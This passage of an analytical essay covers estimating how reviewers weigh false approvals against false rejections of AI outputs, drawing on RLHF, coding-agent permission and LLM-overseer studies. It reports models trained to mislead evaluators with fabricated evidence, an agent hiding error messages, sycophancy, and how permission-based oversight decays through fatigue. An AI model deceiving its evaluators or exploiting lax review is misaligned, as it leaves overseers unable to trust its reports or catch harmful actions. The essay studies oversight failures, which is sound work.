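The size of the error is easy to work out if the reviewer's beliefs are wrong by a constant factor. The following derivation is not in Laidlaw and Russell's paper, but it uses only their threshold rule. Let R be the reviewer's cost ratio, c/(1 − c). The reviewer approves a draft when the odds they believe it has of being acceptable are at least R. If those odds are k times the true odds, the reviewer approves when

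k × q/(1 − q) ≥ R, or q/(1 − q) ≥ R/k.

An analyst who knows the true probabilities will therefore report a cost ratio of R/k instead of R. With a true ratio of 9 and k = 3, the analyst reports 3, or c = 0.75 instead of 0.9. A reviewer could have k = 3 just from overestimating the model's quality. If 80% of drafts are acceptable, the odds that a draft is acceptable are 4 to 1 before anyone reads it, but a reviewer who thinks 92% are acceptable starts from 12 to 1.

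The approvals don't reveal the problem. Multiplying all the odds by the same number keeps the drafts in the same order, so one threshold still fits every decision. All the reviewers in this table approve the same drafts.

| True cost ratio | k | Reviewer's view of the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | Too pessimistic |
| 3 | 1 | Accurate |
| 9 | 3 | Too optimistic |
| 30 | 10 | Far too optimistic |

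The approvals determine R/k, but not R or k separately. An analyst who has reason to think k is between 1 and 3 can infer that the true ratio, R, is between 3 and 9.

Reviewers may also exaggerate the evidence in both directions, which makes strict and lenient reviewers alike look more moderate than they are. Suppose true odds of 3 to 1 feel like 9 to 1, and true odds of 1 to 3 feel like 1 to 9. A strict reviewer with R = 9 will again seem to have a ratio of 3, and a lenient one with R = 1/9 will seem to have a ratio of 1/3.

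An automated reviewer set to c = 0.75 would repeat the mistake even if its own probabilities were perfect. It would approve drafts with q = 0.8, for example, which a reviewer with c = 0.9 should reject.

### Why more behaviour does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person as a set of values plus a "planner", which turns those values into actions and includes the person's biases and false beliefs. They assume that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

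They prove (Theorem 1) that for any behaviour and any values, some planner produces that behaviour from those values. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the values are. A reviewer who approves at 0.75 and above might be a rational person with a cost ratio of 3 or an optimist with a ratio of 9. The reviewer might also be someone who approves out of habit and cares about neither error, or someone who wants bad drafts approved but always picks the option that serves their aims worst.

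Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one, because absurd explanations, such as pure habit, are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner. Reversing both adds very little to a program, so the perverse reviewer is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favours the sensible explanation.

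Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the values or the planner, which can't be derived from behaviour. Inverse decision theory assumes that reviewers minimise expected loss using calibrated beliefs, which is a strong assumption of this kind. Relaxing it to allow for a constant k adds only one unknown number, so the ambiguity is far milder than in the theorem. An analyst can also gather evidence other than behaviour, for instance by asking reviewers what they believe, but it is another assumption about the planner that reviewers act on the beliefs they report.

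### How often people approve wrong outputs

The best-known experiment on misled evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), compared people's judgments of outputs that language models produced before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual form of RLHF, a developer trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains a language model to score highly on it. The experiment used models far weaker than current ones.

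In one task, 35 freelancers read a model's answer and argument about a long passage, then had three minutes to decide which of two answers to the question was right. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The table shows how often the evaluators approved wrong outputs.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
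|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | People's general preferences between chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all the tests the evaluators wrote, and its wrong answers came with more convincing fabricated evidence.

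A change in the evaluators' costs can't explain the increase, because Wen and colleagues used the same payment rule for both models and didn't tell evaluators which model had produced an output. If evaluators approved correct programs as often as before, the odds that an approved program was correct fell by a factor of 47.9/29.6, or about 1.6. Evaluators whose trust was accurate before and didn't change would now have k ≈ 1.6, and an analyst would infer a cost ratio more than a third too low.

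Whether ordinary RLHF has this effect is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. In the question-answering task, the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages, so the language model had little chance of learning to answer correctly but could still learn to be persuasive.

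Chandna and colleagues fixed one of the two question settings and used a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model exploiting the reward model. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. Cutting the passages therefore can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

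In a reply included in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who lack the time to check it. The critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if similar flaws explained most of the effect in the programming task. The dispute is about why the models produced misleading outputs. It doesn't affect the finding that people approved those outputs more often, which is what matters for inferring c.

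*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with harder questions. High school graduates judged the model DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew some science but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and saw one of five kinds of explanation.

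Palod and colleagues report that "false trust", the share of approved answers that were wrong, ranged from 41% to 47%. We can use the paper's other figures to calculate the false-approval rate, which is instead the share of wrong answers that participants approved. If we assume bell curves, we can also calculate the sensitivity, d′.

| What participants saw | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ |
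|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.3 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but sensitivity was at least as high among people who saw the full reasoning. The full reasoning also made them more willing to approve, which is a change in criterion. With only about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, even the gap between 47% and 58% could be due to chance.

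This experiment also gives a rough estimate of k, because participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Both errors were therefore equally bad for anyone who cared only about the money, so R = 1. Applying the formula for crowd annotators' cost ratios to the group that saw the full reasoning gives 0.79. This implies k ≈ 1.27, as though the group believed that 56% of the answers were correct instead of 50%.

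These rates come from people who couldn't check the answers, so they don't apply to reviewers in general. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people had formed their own view and much less often adopted wrong answers that contradicted it.

### Assigning feedback to what the evaluator believed

An analyst who knows what an evaluator believed can correct for mistakes in that belief. In an early experiment on learning from feedback, evaluators watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré propose that the learner treat such approval as approval of grasping the ball, because that is what the evaluators believed had happened.

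In their model, an evaluator cares about certain features of an AI system's behaviour and places a value on each. The behaviour's true worth, called its return, is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The feedback is the same sum but uses the strengths the evaluator believes are present. The learner knows both the true and believed strengths, so it works out the values from the feedback and combines them with the true strengths to calculate the true return.

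One of their examples concerns code that may contain a security vulnerability. Suppose two blocks of code both work and both contain a vulnerability, but an evaluator notices it only in the first and scores that block −6 and the second 4 (the scores are invented). If a learner assumes both scores are accurate, they contradict each other, because the blocks are equivalent. But if the learner has information about what the evaluator noticed, it can infer that working code is worth 4 and a vulnerability −10, so the second block is also worth −6.

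If the evaluator had seen only the second block, the feedback would have been the same whether the evaluator hated vulnerabilities or liked them, and an AI system trained on the inferred values might even seek them out. Lang and Forré's Proposition 2.7 describes this remaining ambiguity in general. The ambiguity consists of all the changes to the return that come from changing the evaluator's values without changing any of the feedback.

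Theorem 2.11 shows that the ambiguity vanishes if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of feature combinations that the evaluator believed were present in some observation. The evaluator may therefore misjudge many outputs, but must sometimes notice each kind of problem. Prior knowledge can replace some of this feedback. For example, if the learner already knew that the evaluator disliked vulnerabilities exactly as much as syntax errors, feedback on syntax errors would be enough.

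Nobody can list all of a real evaluator's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré therefore let the learner use a different model that "covers" the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, any values in it that fit the feedback give the right returns (Theorem 3.2). A broader model is more likely to cover the true one, but it may leave more ambiguity.

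They suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a capable AI model. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, they would prompt that model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might have the same blind spots. They have not tested this proposal and call imitating human beliefs its most speculative part.

The approach extends *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which Lang wrote with Stuart Russell and others. That paper represents an evaluator's belief as a probability for each thing the AI system might have done, given what the evaluator saw. In one example, an agent installing software can hide error messages. When the log shows nothing, the evaluator doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors.

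The paper also used simulated evaluators to test learners that took the evaluator's beliefs into account. These learners found the best behaviour in three of four cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The learners failed in the fourth case because some ambiguity remained. Theorem 5.4 shows that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the beliefs attributed to the evaluator cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

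Both papers are mainly theoretical, and they concern returns rather than the tradeoff between two errors. Lang and Forré assume that the evaluator gives a numerical score, while an approval shows only that the believed probability was at least c. But the same correction works for approvals if the analyst knows k. Multiplying the reported ratio of 3 by k = 3 recovers the true ratio of 9, and a 10% error in k causes a 10% error in the ratio.

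### When models learn from the approvals

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the relationship between the evidence and the correct answer is fixed. Training a model on approvals changes this relationship, because the model learns to produce whatever reviewers approve. In April 2025, an update led the model GPT-4o to praise a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites this as an example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions linking the preferences in the training data to such changes in behaviour.

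A model can improve overall while its good-looking outputs become less trustworthy. Suppose that 80% of drafts are good, 16% are obviously bad and 4% are bad but look good. Training then turns half of the obviously bad drafts into good ones and the other half into bad ones that look good. The share of drafts that are good rises to 88%, but the share of good-looking drafts that are bad rises from about 5% to 12%.

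| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts | 80% | 88% |
| Obviously bad drafts | 16% | 0% |
| Bad drafts that look good | 4% | 12% |
| Chance that a good-looking draft is good | 95% | 88% |

The odds that a good-looking draft is good have fallen from 20 to about 7.3, so a reviewer who hasn't noticed the change has k ≈ 2.7. With c = 0.9, this reviewer will approve every draft, though they should now reject them all. An analyst with up-to-date labels will wrongly conclude that c is at most 0.88. An analyst with old labels will correctly conclude that c is at most 0.95, because those labels still match what the reviewer believes.

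Training also removes the cases needed to estimate c. Every draft now looks the same to the reviewer and gets approved, so no number of decisions can put a lower limit on c.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* shows that if reviewers knew exactly how the trained model behaved and reasoned perfectly from what they saw, their feedback would be right on average, even when they saw very little. The paper calls these conditions unrealistic. A more practical safeguard is to train on correctness where a computer can check it. When Wen and colleagues did so, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

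### Asking reviewers how sure they are

If reviewers state a probability for each draft as well as a decision, the analyst can find c without knowing which drafts are acceptable. The optimistic reviewer with c = 0.9 and k = 3 starts approving drafts once they seem 90% likely to be acceptable, though only 75% of such drafts are. From the stated probabilities, the analyst finds a threshold of 0.9, which is the reviewer's true c.

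This works only if reviewers report what they believe, and the way they are paid can discourage that. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues' evaluators stated their confidence as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Evaluators who claimed certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who answered 25% or 75% earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong. For someone with a chance p of being right, claiming certainty earns 1 + 8p dollars on average, and the less confident answer earns 2 + 2p. Certainty pays better whenever p is above 1/6, so evaluators who only leaned one way would have earned most by claiming to be sure. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these answers as true probabilities.

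A proper scoring rule avoids this problem by making an honest answer the most profitable one. For example, a company could pay 1 − (p − y)² for a stated probability p, where y is 1 if the draft turns out to be acceptable and 0 if not.

The reviewer must also approve or reject the draft separately from stating a probability. Wen and colleagues counted any confidence above 50% as approval, so their data can't show what probability the evaluators would have required. But a reviewer who has just approved a draft may state a high probability to justify the decision. Asking for the probability first, or on another day, reduces this risk, though the reviewer's beliefs may then shift when the stakes become clear, as happened with the small language models that Yamin and colleagues studied.

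### Auditing a random sample

Expert checks on a random sample of drafts reveal the true probabilities. With only these checks and the approvals, the analyst learns R/k more accurately but still can't separate R from k. If the analyst also has the reviewer's stated probabilities, they can estimate both. If drafts that a reviewer calls 90% likely to be acceptable turn out to be acceptable 75% of the time, the believed odds are 9, the true odds are 3 and k is 3. About 100 such drafts are enough to tell 75% from 90% with roughly a 2% chance of error either way.

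The company can also show reviewers the audit results so they can correct their beliefs. Their decisions would then more closely reflect how they weigh false approvals against false rejections, but the company would need a new audit whenever it retrained the model on their approvals. An audit won't reveal errors that the expert and the reviewers both miss.

### Changing the stakes on purpose

A company can also learn about k by changing the consequences of each error and observing how the threshold moves. Telling reviewers only that false approvals are now twice as serious would not help, because the threshold, measured in true odds, would double whatever the value of k.

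Adding known sums of money works better. Suppose a reviewer minds a false approval as much as losing $9 and a false rejection as much as losing $1, and k is 3. The company introduces a fine for one kind of error at a time.

| Fine | Reviewer's cost ratio | Threshold in true odds | Threshold in true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| $9 for each false approval | 18 | 6 | 0.86 |
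| $1 for each false rejection | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 |

The analyst sees only the fines and the thresholds. The $9 fine doubled the threshold, so it must have doubled the cost of a false approval from $9 to $18. The $1 fine halved the threshold, so a false rejection originally cost $1. The true cost ratio is therefore 9, and dividing it by the original threshold of 3 gives k = 3. The reviewer never has to state a probability, but the company needs audited drafts to locate the thresholds and to know when to charge the fines.

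The calculation assumes that the reviewer weighs fines like the other costs and that the stakes don't change the reviewer's beliefs. People often adjust their criteria less than the rewards warrant. If the first fine had moved the threshold only from 3 to 4.5, the analyst would have estimated the original cost of a false approval at $18 instead of $9, and both the cost ratio and k would have been double their correct values. Trying several sizes of fine would help reveal this underadjustment, because the threshold should rise by the same amount for each extra dollar.

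## Developers approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Many agents ask for permission before they act, so their users may approve or reject dozens or hundreds of requests a day. A false approval lets the agent do something it shouldn't, and a false rejection blocks a harmless action. These records contain far more decisions than those of any doctor or judge, but very few of the decisions help much in estimating c.

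### How often users approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for whole tasks. An analyst would therefore need about 260 plans to collect 100 rejections, compared with about 3,300 permission requests. But some users may reject a plan only because they want a detail changed.

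Many users stop deciding case by case as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

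Interruptions are a poor substitute for rejections because users interrupt for various reasons. The most common, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. A user who doesn't interrupt may have approved of the action or may not have been watching.

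Users who turn off approval requests also drop out of the record of decisions, and those who remain are probably more cautious than average. The record will shrink further because Anthropic began making an automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

### How few requests are borderline

OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without asking for permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review because they crossed the sandbox boundary, and an automated reviewer denied seven.

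Suppose one request in a thousand has a posterior probability at most 0.05 above a user's threshold, and another one in a thousand at most 0.05 below it. Theorem 4.2 then requires log(40)/0.001, or about 3,700, decisions from that user to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. At 100 requests a day, this takes 37 working days, long enough for the user's habits to change. Pooling many users' decisions would be quicker, but the users may not share the same c.

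A sandbox can make the remaining requests more informative. If every borderline action crosses the sandbox's boundary, asking only about the 720 actions that cross it makes borderline cases about 14 times as common among the requests. The agent still has to perform as many actions to produce enough borderline cases, but the user makes far fewer decisions.

If a user reads every request and approves them all, the analyst can infer only an upper bound on c. For example, if the most doubtful request had a 97% chance of being acceptable, c is at most 0.97, so the user considers a false approval at most 32 times as bad as a false rejection.

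The bound is even weaker for someone who approves without reading, because they have made only one decision, about requests in general. If 99.5% of requests are acceptable, approving everything is at least as good as rejecting everything when c is at most 0.995, so a user who considers a false approval 199 times as bad as a false rejection might still click "approve" every time.

The two kinds of user are hard to tell apart in the record. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default.

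Reading a request carefully may not help much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission requests usually show a command but not its effects. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains. The analyst must therefore base q on the command alone, even if the analyst has read the script.

### Different stakes for different actions

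A single value of c can't describe a developer's tradeoff for both reading a file and deleting a database. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. The survey also found that 56.1% would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine.

Laidlaw and Russell extend inverse decision theory to losses that depend on an attribute of the case. The best rule then has a separate threshold for each value of the attribute, so the analyst can split the record by that attribute and estimate c for each part.

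They proposed the extension as a test of fairness. An emergency doctor might, for instance, apply different thresholds to patients with and without insurance. If the thresholds are equal, the doctor's decisions meet a standard called group calibration, which means they are equivalent to applying one cutoff to a score, and patients with the same score are equally likely to be having a heart attack, insured or not. If the thresholds differ and some patients fall between them, the decisions fail the standard.

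Estimating the thresholds directly avoids a problem that can arise with the simpler method of comparing how often treatment turned out to be necessary in each group. Suppose the doctor treats everyone with at least a 10% chance of a heart attack. If most treated patients with insurance have a 15% chance and most of those without it have a 60% chance, treatment will turn out to be necessary much more often for the uninsured patients, even though the doctor applies the same threshold to both groups. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality.

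For a coding agent, the attribute could be the type of action. Theorem 4.2 then applies to each type separately, so each type needs its own borderline cases. If there are three types and the analyst wants less than a 5% chance that any estimate is off by more than 0.05, each estimate can be allowed a third of that 5% risk, which replaces log(40) in the formula with log(120), or about 4.8. The shares and densities in this table are invented.

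| Type of action | Share of requests | Density near the threshold | Decisions needed of this type | Requests needed in the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 70% | 0.02 | 4,788 | 6,840 |
| Changing files | 29% | 0.2 | 479 | 1,652 |
| Deleting files | 1% | 1 | 96 | 9,600 |

Estimating c for deletions takes the fewest decisions because so many deletions are doubtful, but the record has to cover the longest period because deletions are rare. An error of 0.05 in c would still be too large for the most harmful deletions, because we couldn't tell whether the developer considers a false approval 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection or only about 20 times as bad.

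The analyst also has to decide which features need their own c. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they consider whether an action fits the task and whether it can be undone. A request that doesn't fit the task is more likely to be a mistake, which lowers q. If the action is irreversible, a mistake does more harm, which raises c. Giving every feature its own c would leave too little data to estimate each one and, as with the bail judges, could explain almost any pattern of decisions.

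Users can also set rules for whole categories of action in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with people who had no professional software background and who supervised a simulated agent handling tasks such as email and purchases. In one group, each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

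Choosing "allow" for a category would imply that c is no higher than the average q the person expects in it, and choosing "never" would imply that c is no lower. But people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postpones the decision and gives neither bound. The agent then proposed actions that went beyond the user's request and carried out 148 of them in this group, 133 of which the user had approved by hand. Those 133 weren't necessarily all false approvals, since some users may have been happy with an action they hadn't asked for. To estimate c, an analyst would need to know which actions each user considered acceptable.

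### Rare errors and the cost of vigilance

According to earlier research summarised in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. Psychologists who study visual search call this the low-prevalence effect.

Anthropic tested something similar with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

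Missing rare errors can be rational. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and considers a false approval nine times as bad as a false rejection. If 20% of requests are bad, a reviewer using the best criterion approves 8% of the bad ones. If only one request in a thousand is bad, the reviewer should approve 91% of the bad ones, because nearly every request that looks suspicious is fine. An analyst who allows for this change in the criterion can still recover c.

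Inattention is harder to correct for, because it lowers sensitivity, and low sensitivity can be mistaken for a preference. If d′ stayed at 2 and testers' beliefs about how common bad requests are didn't change, the fall from 17% to 5% would imply that testers who saw the command late in a session considered a false approval only a quarter as bad, relative to a false rejection, as those who saw it early. It is more likely that the testers who saw it late had stopped paying attention.

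A single careless approval can also make the simple estimate far too low. If a user approves a command that had a 1% chance of being acceptable, the analyst must set c to 0.01 or lower, which implies that the user considers a false approval at most about a hundredth as bad as a false rejection.

The results may also exaggerate the problem, because the testers had little reason to avoid a false approval. They weren't working on their own code, and the dangerous command couldn't harm them. Commands this extreme, like other test items with obvious answers, also can't be used to locate a tester's threshold. Ambiguous requests would be more useful. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the copies on their own computer, but the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server.

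Getting people to check an agent's work carefully becomes more expensive as the agent improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox, which Knowledge at Wharton summarises in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. When an AI system rarely fails, people must put effort into checking work that is almost always right, so an organisation has to pay them more to keep doing it. The organisation may then rationally rely on the AI alone, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

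Suppose reading a request takes five cents' worth of a programmer's time and always reveals whether the action is bad. If one in a hundred of an agent's requests is bad, reading them is worthwhile only if catching a bad action saves at least $5. For a better agent, with one bad request in a thousand, it must save at least $50. A programmer for whom a bad action costs $20 should therefore read the first agent's requests and approve the second's unread. If the programmer switched from the first agent to the second, an analyst who ignored the cost of reading would conclude that the programmer had become more tolerant of bad actions, although the programmer's c had not changed.

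In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence that a user wants the same decision in future, because the approvals may result from fatigue or a deadline.

### Training on approvals

Approvals can also serve as training data. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model on outputs that people have labelled only as good or bad. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses. The developer chooses a weight λ_D for good (desirable) examples and a weight λ_U for bad (undesirable) ones.

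Let s be a number between 0 and 1 that rises as training makes an output more probable than it was in the original model. KTO's loss is λ_D(1 − s) for a good example and λ_U s for a bad one. If people label an output good with probability q, the expected loss is

qλ_D(1 − s) + (1 − q)λ_U s.

For each output taken separately, raising s reduces this loss exactly when q is above c = λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). This is the same threshold rule as before, so the ratio of the weights acts as a cost ratio. If the weights are equal, c = 0.5.

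Developers may instead choose the weights to correct for uneven data. The usual advice is to make the good and bad examples count about equally in total. With 97% approvals, each rejection then gets about 32 times the weight of an approval, which sets c at about 0.97 whatever the users think of the two errors.

A c recovered by inverse decision theory could replace that figure, but only if the labels record whether each action was acceptable, as judged by an expert audit, for example. Users' approvals already reflect their c, so weighting approvals by c counts the users' dislike of false approvals twice. Suppose users with c = 0.9 see an action that is 92% likely to be acceptable, and approve it 80% of the time because they sometimes make mistakes. Equal weights encourage the action, as these users would want, but a weight ratio of 9 discourages it because users approve it less than 90% of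 the time.

Companies also set the tradeoff by hand when they build automated reviewers. Anthropic tested a fast filter that blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of actions that exceeded the agent's instructions. It chose to add a slower check of the actions the filter flagged, which cut the false rejection rate to 0.4% but raised the false approval rate to 17%.

As with the cervical screening procedure, that choice implies a range for the cost ratio. If one action in a thousand is bad, and leaving aside running costs, the combination is better than no reviewer only if a false approval is at least about 5 times as bad as a false rejection, and better than the filter alone only if it is at most about 780 times as bad. If one action in 10,000 is bad, both limits are ten times as high. The range is approximate because the figures for missed actions come from only 52 cases.

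A block also does less harm when the agent can find an acceptable alternative without stopping to ask the user, as happened after four of the seven denials in the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues. When false rejections do less harm, c rises even if nobody considers a bad action any worse than before.

The company behind the coding tool Cursor sets the tradeoff through written instructions. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe telling its automated reviewer to be more lenient when the security stakes are lower and more cautious when they are higher. In effect, c depends on an attribute of the action, but the language model has to work out the value. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The developers had to invent examples to test it because the worst cases were too rare in ordinary use.

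## Language-model overseers whose threshold moves while the costs stay fixed

A language model that reviews other models' work is in one way easier to study than a person. An experimenter can show it the same item many times without it remembering, changing one feature of the presentation to see whether its decisions change. If c is a stable property of the overseer, the estimate of c should not depend on features that affect neither the evidence nor the costs of the two errors.

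### Longer accounts of the same work

Chen, Zheng, Zhu and Li ran such a test in *Beyond Accuracy*. Five language-model overseers judged an assistant's restaurant recommendations, which had to meet every criterion in a user's request, such as low prices and good service. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and a flawed one that broke exactly one criterion. The overseers saw excerpts from customer reviews, which always included one that revealed the violation.

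The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had reached the recommendation. Some recommendations came with no account and others with four short steps. A third version went through the criteria one by one, and in the fullest version the assistant also claimed to have double-checked one of them. A template produced these accounts, so flawed recommendations came with the same assurances as correct ones. The researchers also varied whether a label on each excerpt named the restaurant it described. They analysed 4,551 judgements.

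The overseers rejected more than 99% of the flawed recommendations no matter how thorough the account was, and 98% of those rejections named the criterion that was broken. But how often they rejected correct recommendations did change with the account. (Chen and colleagues count a rejection as the positive response, so their "hits" are correct rejections and their "false alarms" are false rejections.) The table shows the false rejection rates of the three models whose rates changed most.

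| Overseer | No labels, no account | No labels, fullest account | Labels, no account | Labels, fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| minimax-m2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| gemma-3-27b | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without labels, Opus 4.6's rate rose from 22% to 30% and Opus 4.7's from 26% to 37%. Both rates stayed nearly flat with labels.

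Without labels, an overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a complaint was about, and about 60% of the reasons given for false rejections mentioned this. Labels eliminated that reason and cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. But even with labels, fuller accounts led the three models in the table to reject more correct work, often because no review confirmed that the restaurant met some criterion. Length alone doesn't explain the effect, since the fullest account caused no more false rejections overall than the slightly shorter one that went through the criteria.

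Chen and colleagues also calculate when a detailed account is worth including. Among 1,000 unlabelled recommendations, half of them flawed, the overseers would make 7 false approvals and 195 false rejections without an account. With the criterion-by-criterion account, they would make no false approvals and 300 false rejections. The account is therefore worth including only if a false approval is at least 105/7 = 15 times as bad as a false rejection. This figure is rough because it depends on just four missed errors in the experiment. It also assumes that half the recommendations are flawed. If only 5% were, a false approval would have to be at least 285 times as bad.

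### What an analyst would infer

Nobody told the overseers that the seriousness of either error had changed. We can still apply the formula for crowd annotators' cost ratios to the pooled results without labels if we assume that the overseers expected half the recommendations to be flawed.

| Account | False rejections | Implied cost ratio | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 10 | 0.91 |
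| Four steps | 50% | 12 | 0.93 |
| Criterion by criterion | 60% | 69 | 0.99 |
| With a claimed double-check | 60% | 69 | 0.99 |

An analyst who saw only the first condition would conclude that the overseers consider a false approval about 10 times as bad as a false rejection, while one who saw only the last would conclude 69 times. If the true ratio is 10, the detailed accounts make the overseers' decisions worse by the overseers' own standards, because 10 is below the break-even ratio of 15.

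The size of the jump is very uncertain. In each of the last two conditions, the overseers approved none of about 285 flawed recommendations, so their true false-approval rate could be anything up to about 1%. A rate of 1% would imply a cost ratio of about 14, and a much lower rate would imply a ratio far above 69.

The results for qwen3-next-80b show how badly this can go wrong. Its reported criteria fit a model that rejected all 57 flawed recommendations both without an account and with the fullest one. The standard correction for a perfect score then puts its sensitivity at 2.2 without an account and 0.7 with the fullest. Its implied cost ratio falls from 17 to 4, even though it rejects almost everything when given the fullest account. If its sensitivity had stayed at 2.2, the ratio would have risen to about 460. Chen and colleagues say that sensitivity did not collapse, which is true of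 the pooled results, but the data are not enough to tell whether it is true of this model.

The limits based on error rates alone are safer but less informative. They put c between 0.28 and 0.98 without an account, and at 0.38 or higher with the criterion-by-criterion account. These ranges overlap, so an analyst using them would not report a change. An analyst who knew the posterior probability that each recommendation was correct would find a higher threshold with the fuller accounts. The accounts carried no information about which recommendations were correct, so these probabilities stayed the same while the overseers rejected more.

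### Beliefs or values

A defender of the method could reply that the accounts changed the overseers' beliefs but not their values. The instructions said that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and a model might take elaborate assurances as a warning sign. An overseer that underestimates the odds that a recommendation is acceptable looks stricter than it is, just as an overconfident reviewer looks more lenient. To explain the rise in the ratio from 10 to 69, the overseers' estimate of those odds would have to fall by a factor of about seven.

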